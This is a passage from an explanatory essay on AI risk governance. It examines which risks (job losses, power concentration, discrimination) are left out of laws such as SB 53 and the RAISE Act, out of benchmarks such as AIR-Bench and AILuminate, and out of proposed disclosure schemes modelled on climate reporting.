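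A developer could honestly conclude that power concentration is not a systemic risk under the Code. The Code requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a company could also gain power by owning data centres or by signing up most of the world's businesses to a fairly ordinary model. But the Code tells developers to consider whether a harm is hard to reverse and whether a few actors can cause it, and power concentration fits both descriptions well. The companies making this judgement have a conflict of interest, because they are among those that might end up with the power.

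These omissions may last. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the law does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk. New York is more flexible, since its oversight office can recommend any change to the law in its yearly reports from 2028. In Illinois, the state has reserved the regulation of AI for itself, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so a city council worried about AI and jobs might not be able to write its own rules.

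The Illinois audits will have the same limits. The law firm Skadden notes that the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls. The earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets auditors see unredacted documents and bars them from having a financial interest in the developer. These rules should make it hard to mislead auditors about biological weapons, but they give auditors no reason to ask about layoffs.

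### How a list becomes a benchmark

Researchers also turn risk lists into benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. AIR-Bench 2024, which shares many authors with *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, has 5,694 prompts covering that study's 314 detailed risk categories, or about 18 for each. Most of the prompts ask for something harmful. Another language model scores each answer on whether the tested model refused or complied.

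The benchmark has prompts on harm to workers because Biden's executive order listed that risk, and the category stayed after Trump revoked the order. A risk listed in a government document can therefore remain in use after the document is revoked, if somebody has built a test from it.

However, the test can only cover the part of a risk that fits into a prompt. A model might earn full marks for refusing to help a manager spy on staff. An employer could still use the same model to replace those staff without making a harmful request for it to refuse.

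AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and academics, uses a shorter list. Its first version, from December 2024, covers 12 hazards: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, intellectual property, privacy, defamation, hate, sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as health and law. Models receive one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent". None of the hazards concerns jobs or power. The hate category doesn't cover a hiring tool that ranks older applicants lower without producing hateful text, so a model could get the top grade and still do that.

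A risk that isn't on the list has no test prompts and therefore no score, whereas a score of zero would lower a model's average and might embarrass its developer. Adding the missing risk might not help much. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in each of AIR-Bench's 314 categories, and researchers add a category in which it refuses none. If every category counts equally, its average falls only to 89.7%. Readers would have to look at the individual category scores to notice the failure.

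Privacy and discrimination take up many of the 314 categories. If the researchers spread the prompts evenly across the categories, a model that is careful about both topics could therefore score well overall despite giving dangerous answers about weapons.

### Scoring 21 governance documents

In April 2026, an analyst scored 21 governance documents on their coverage of 29 types of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. When the analyst grouped the risks into eight broad areas, 58% of the combinations of document and area scored 0 and only 2% scored 3.

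Alignment and control had the highest average, at 1.04, and economic risks had the lowest, at 0.30. Anthropic's safety framework scored 2.3 on alignment and control, well above the AI Act's 1.3, but only 0.3 on economic risks, where Google DeepMind's framework scored 0.0. According to the analyst, this is because documents cover the risks their authors already have tools for. Developers know how to run safety tests, but dealing with job losses would take labour ministries, schools and welfare systems working together.

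The analyst published the reasoning and quotations behind each score so that others could challenge the scores. The analyst chose the documents partly for their relevance to frontier AI, which would tend to raise the scores for alignment and lower those for jobs.

The average can mislead. If each of the 29 risks had one strong law, scoring 3, and none of the other 20 documents mentioned it, the average would be only 0.14. People would arguably be better protected than they are now, but the score would be less than a quarter as high. A more useful result is that 11 of the 29 scored close to zero in every document, including safeguards against people losing skills to AI and financial regulation to prevent AI from destabilising the economy.

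### Whether other laws cover the omitted risks

Supporters of short lists can reply that a law on catastrophes doesn't need to cover everything. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, points out that most other state AI laws focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception. The RAISE Act also leaves duties under other laws in place. On this view, RAISE omits some risks only because other laws deal with them.

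The argument that other laws cover the risks a list omits is strongest for discrimination and privacy. Derek Mobley could sue Workday under an age-discrimination law that doesn't mention AI, and the GDPR applies to personal data whatever software a company uses. But there can still be a gap before the other rules apply. The EU Code's drafters made discrimination optional partly because other parts of the AI Act would deal with it. Saeri and colleagues note that the EU has since postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which include hiring software, to December 2027 or later.

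Other laws do much less about job losses. Employment law may require a company to give notice or consult staff, but it generally doesn't stop an employer from replacing people with software. Product liability law compensates people injured by a defective product, but the bank's chatbot isn't defective, since it does the job the bank bought it for.

Competition law, the most obvious law to use against power concentration, covers only part of the problem. Regulators can use it to block a merger or punish a company for abusing a dominant position, but a company that becomes dominant by making a better product has usually broken no competition law. The law also isn't meant to limit political or military power, which a developer might gain without dominating any market.

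Biological weapons are also a problem for the reply that other laws cover the omitted harms. Making one was already a serious crime in the United States, but legislators still included the subject in SB 53, presumably because they wanted to prevent an attack and not just punish it. So the disagreement is about which harms can safely be left to other laws after they happen. That approach is easier to defend for one unfairly rejected applicant, who might win compensation, than for power concentration, which could make courts and legislators too weak to reverse it.

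In a comment on the Code's first draft, Hugging Face warned that work on the listed risks could take money and attention from risks with better recent evidence. The same distraction argument appears in the debate over public concern, but it is more plausible for compliance budgets because a developer's safety staff have limited hours. Nobody seems to have measured whether this has happened, though, and Hugging Face, which hosts models from many small developers, had its own reasons to want lighter duties.

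### Standard disclosure lists

Some researchers want to deal with omissions by having companies report against a standard list. The Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting scheme that the OECD launched in February 2025, is an early version of this. Twenty-four organisations took part in the first round, and reviewers found their answers vague and hard to compare. According to Saeri and colleagues, a revised form in May 2026 has more structured questions but still doesn't ask which risks an organisation faces or which precaution addresses which risk.

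Saeri and colleagues propose a three-tier reporting scheme. All large companies would report on a small core of widely shared risks, such as cyberattacks that use AI. Each company would also report on the risks its industry is especially vulnerable to, such as fraud in finance, and the risks it is responsible for because of its role in AI. A bank that uses AI agents would have to discuss what could go wrong when the agents interact.

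The proposal would cover some of the risks that companies now leave out. The MIT team's expert panel rated some industries as extremely vulnerable to power concentration, and none of the large companies in those industries acknowledged that risk. Under the proposal, they would have to address it. But what companies report would then depend on the panel's ratings, so their reports would omit any risk missing from the MIT taxonomy.

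Saeri and colleagues find climate reporting the most encouraging precedent. Companies first reported their emissions in inconsistent ways, an international task force recommended a common format in 2017, and regulators later made reporting compulsory in many places. When Britain required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to similar European firms, according to a 2021 study that Saeri and colleagues cite.

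The evidence on cybersecurity disclosure is less clear but probably more comparable to AI, because companies mostly describe cyber risks in words. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that companies wrote more about these risks after the SEC issued guidance, but researchers still dispute whether the descriptions improved. In 2023 the SEC adopted rules that require companies to explain how they manage cyber risks. Longer reports alone would be a poor result for AI, since many companies' annual filings already contain general warnings about it.

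One reason British companies cut their emissions may be that emissions have a unit, so investors can compare one airline with another and one year with the next. Reporting job losses could have a similar effect if companies had to state how many jobs they cut because of AI, although a company could blame a weak economy instead. Power concentration has no agreed unit, so requiring companies to report on it might produce little more than a general statement written by their lawyers.
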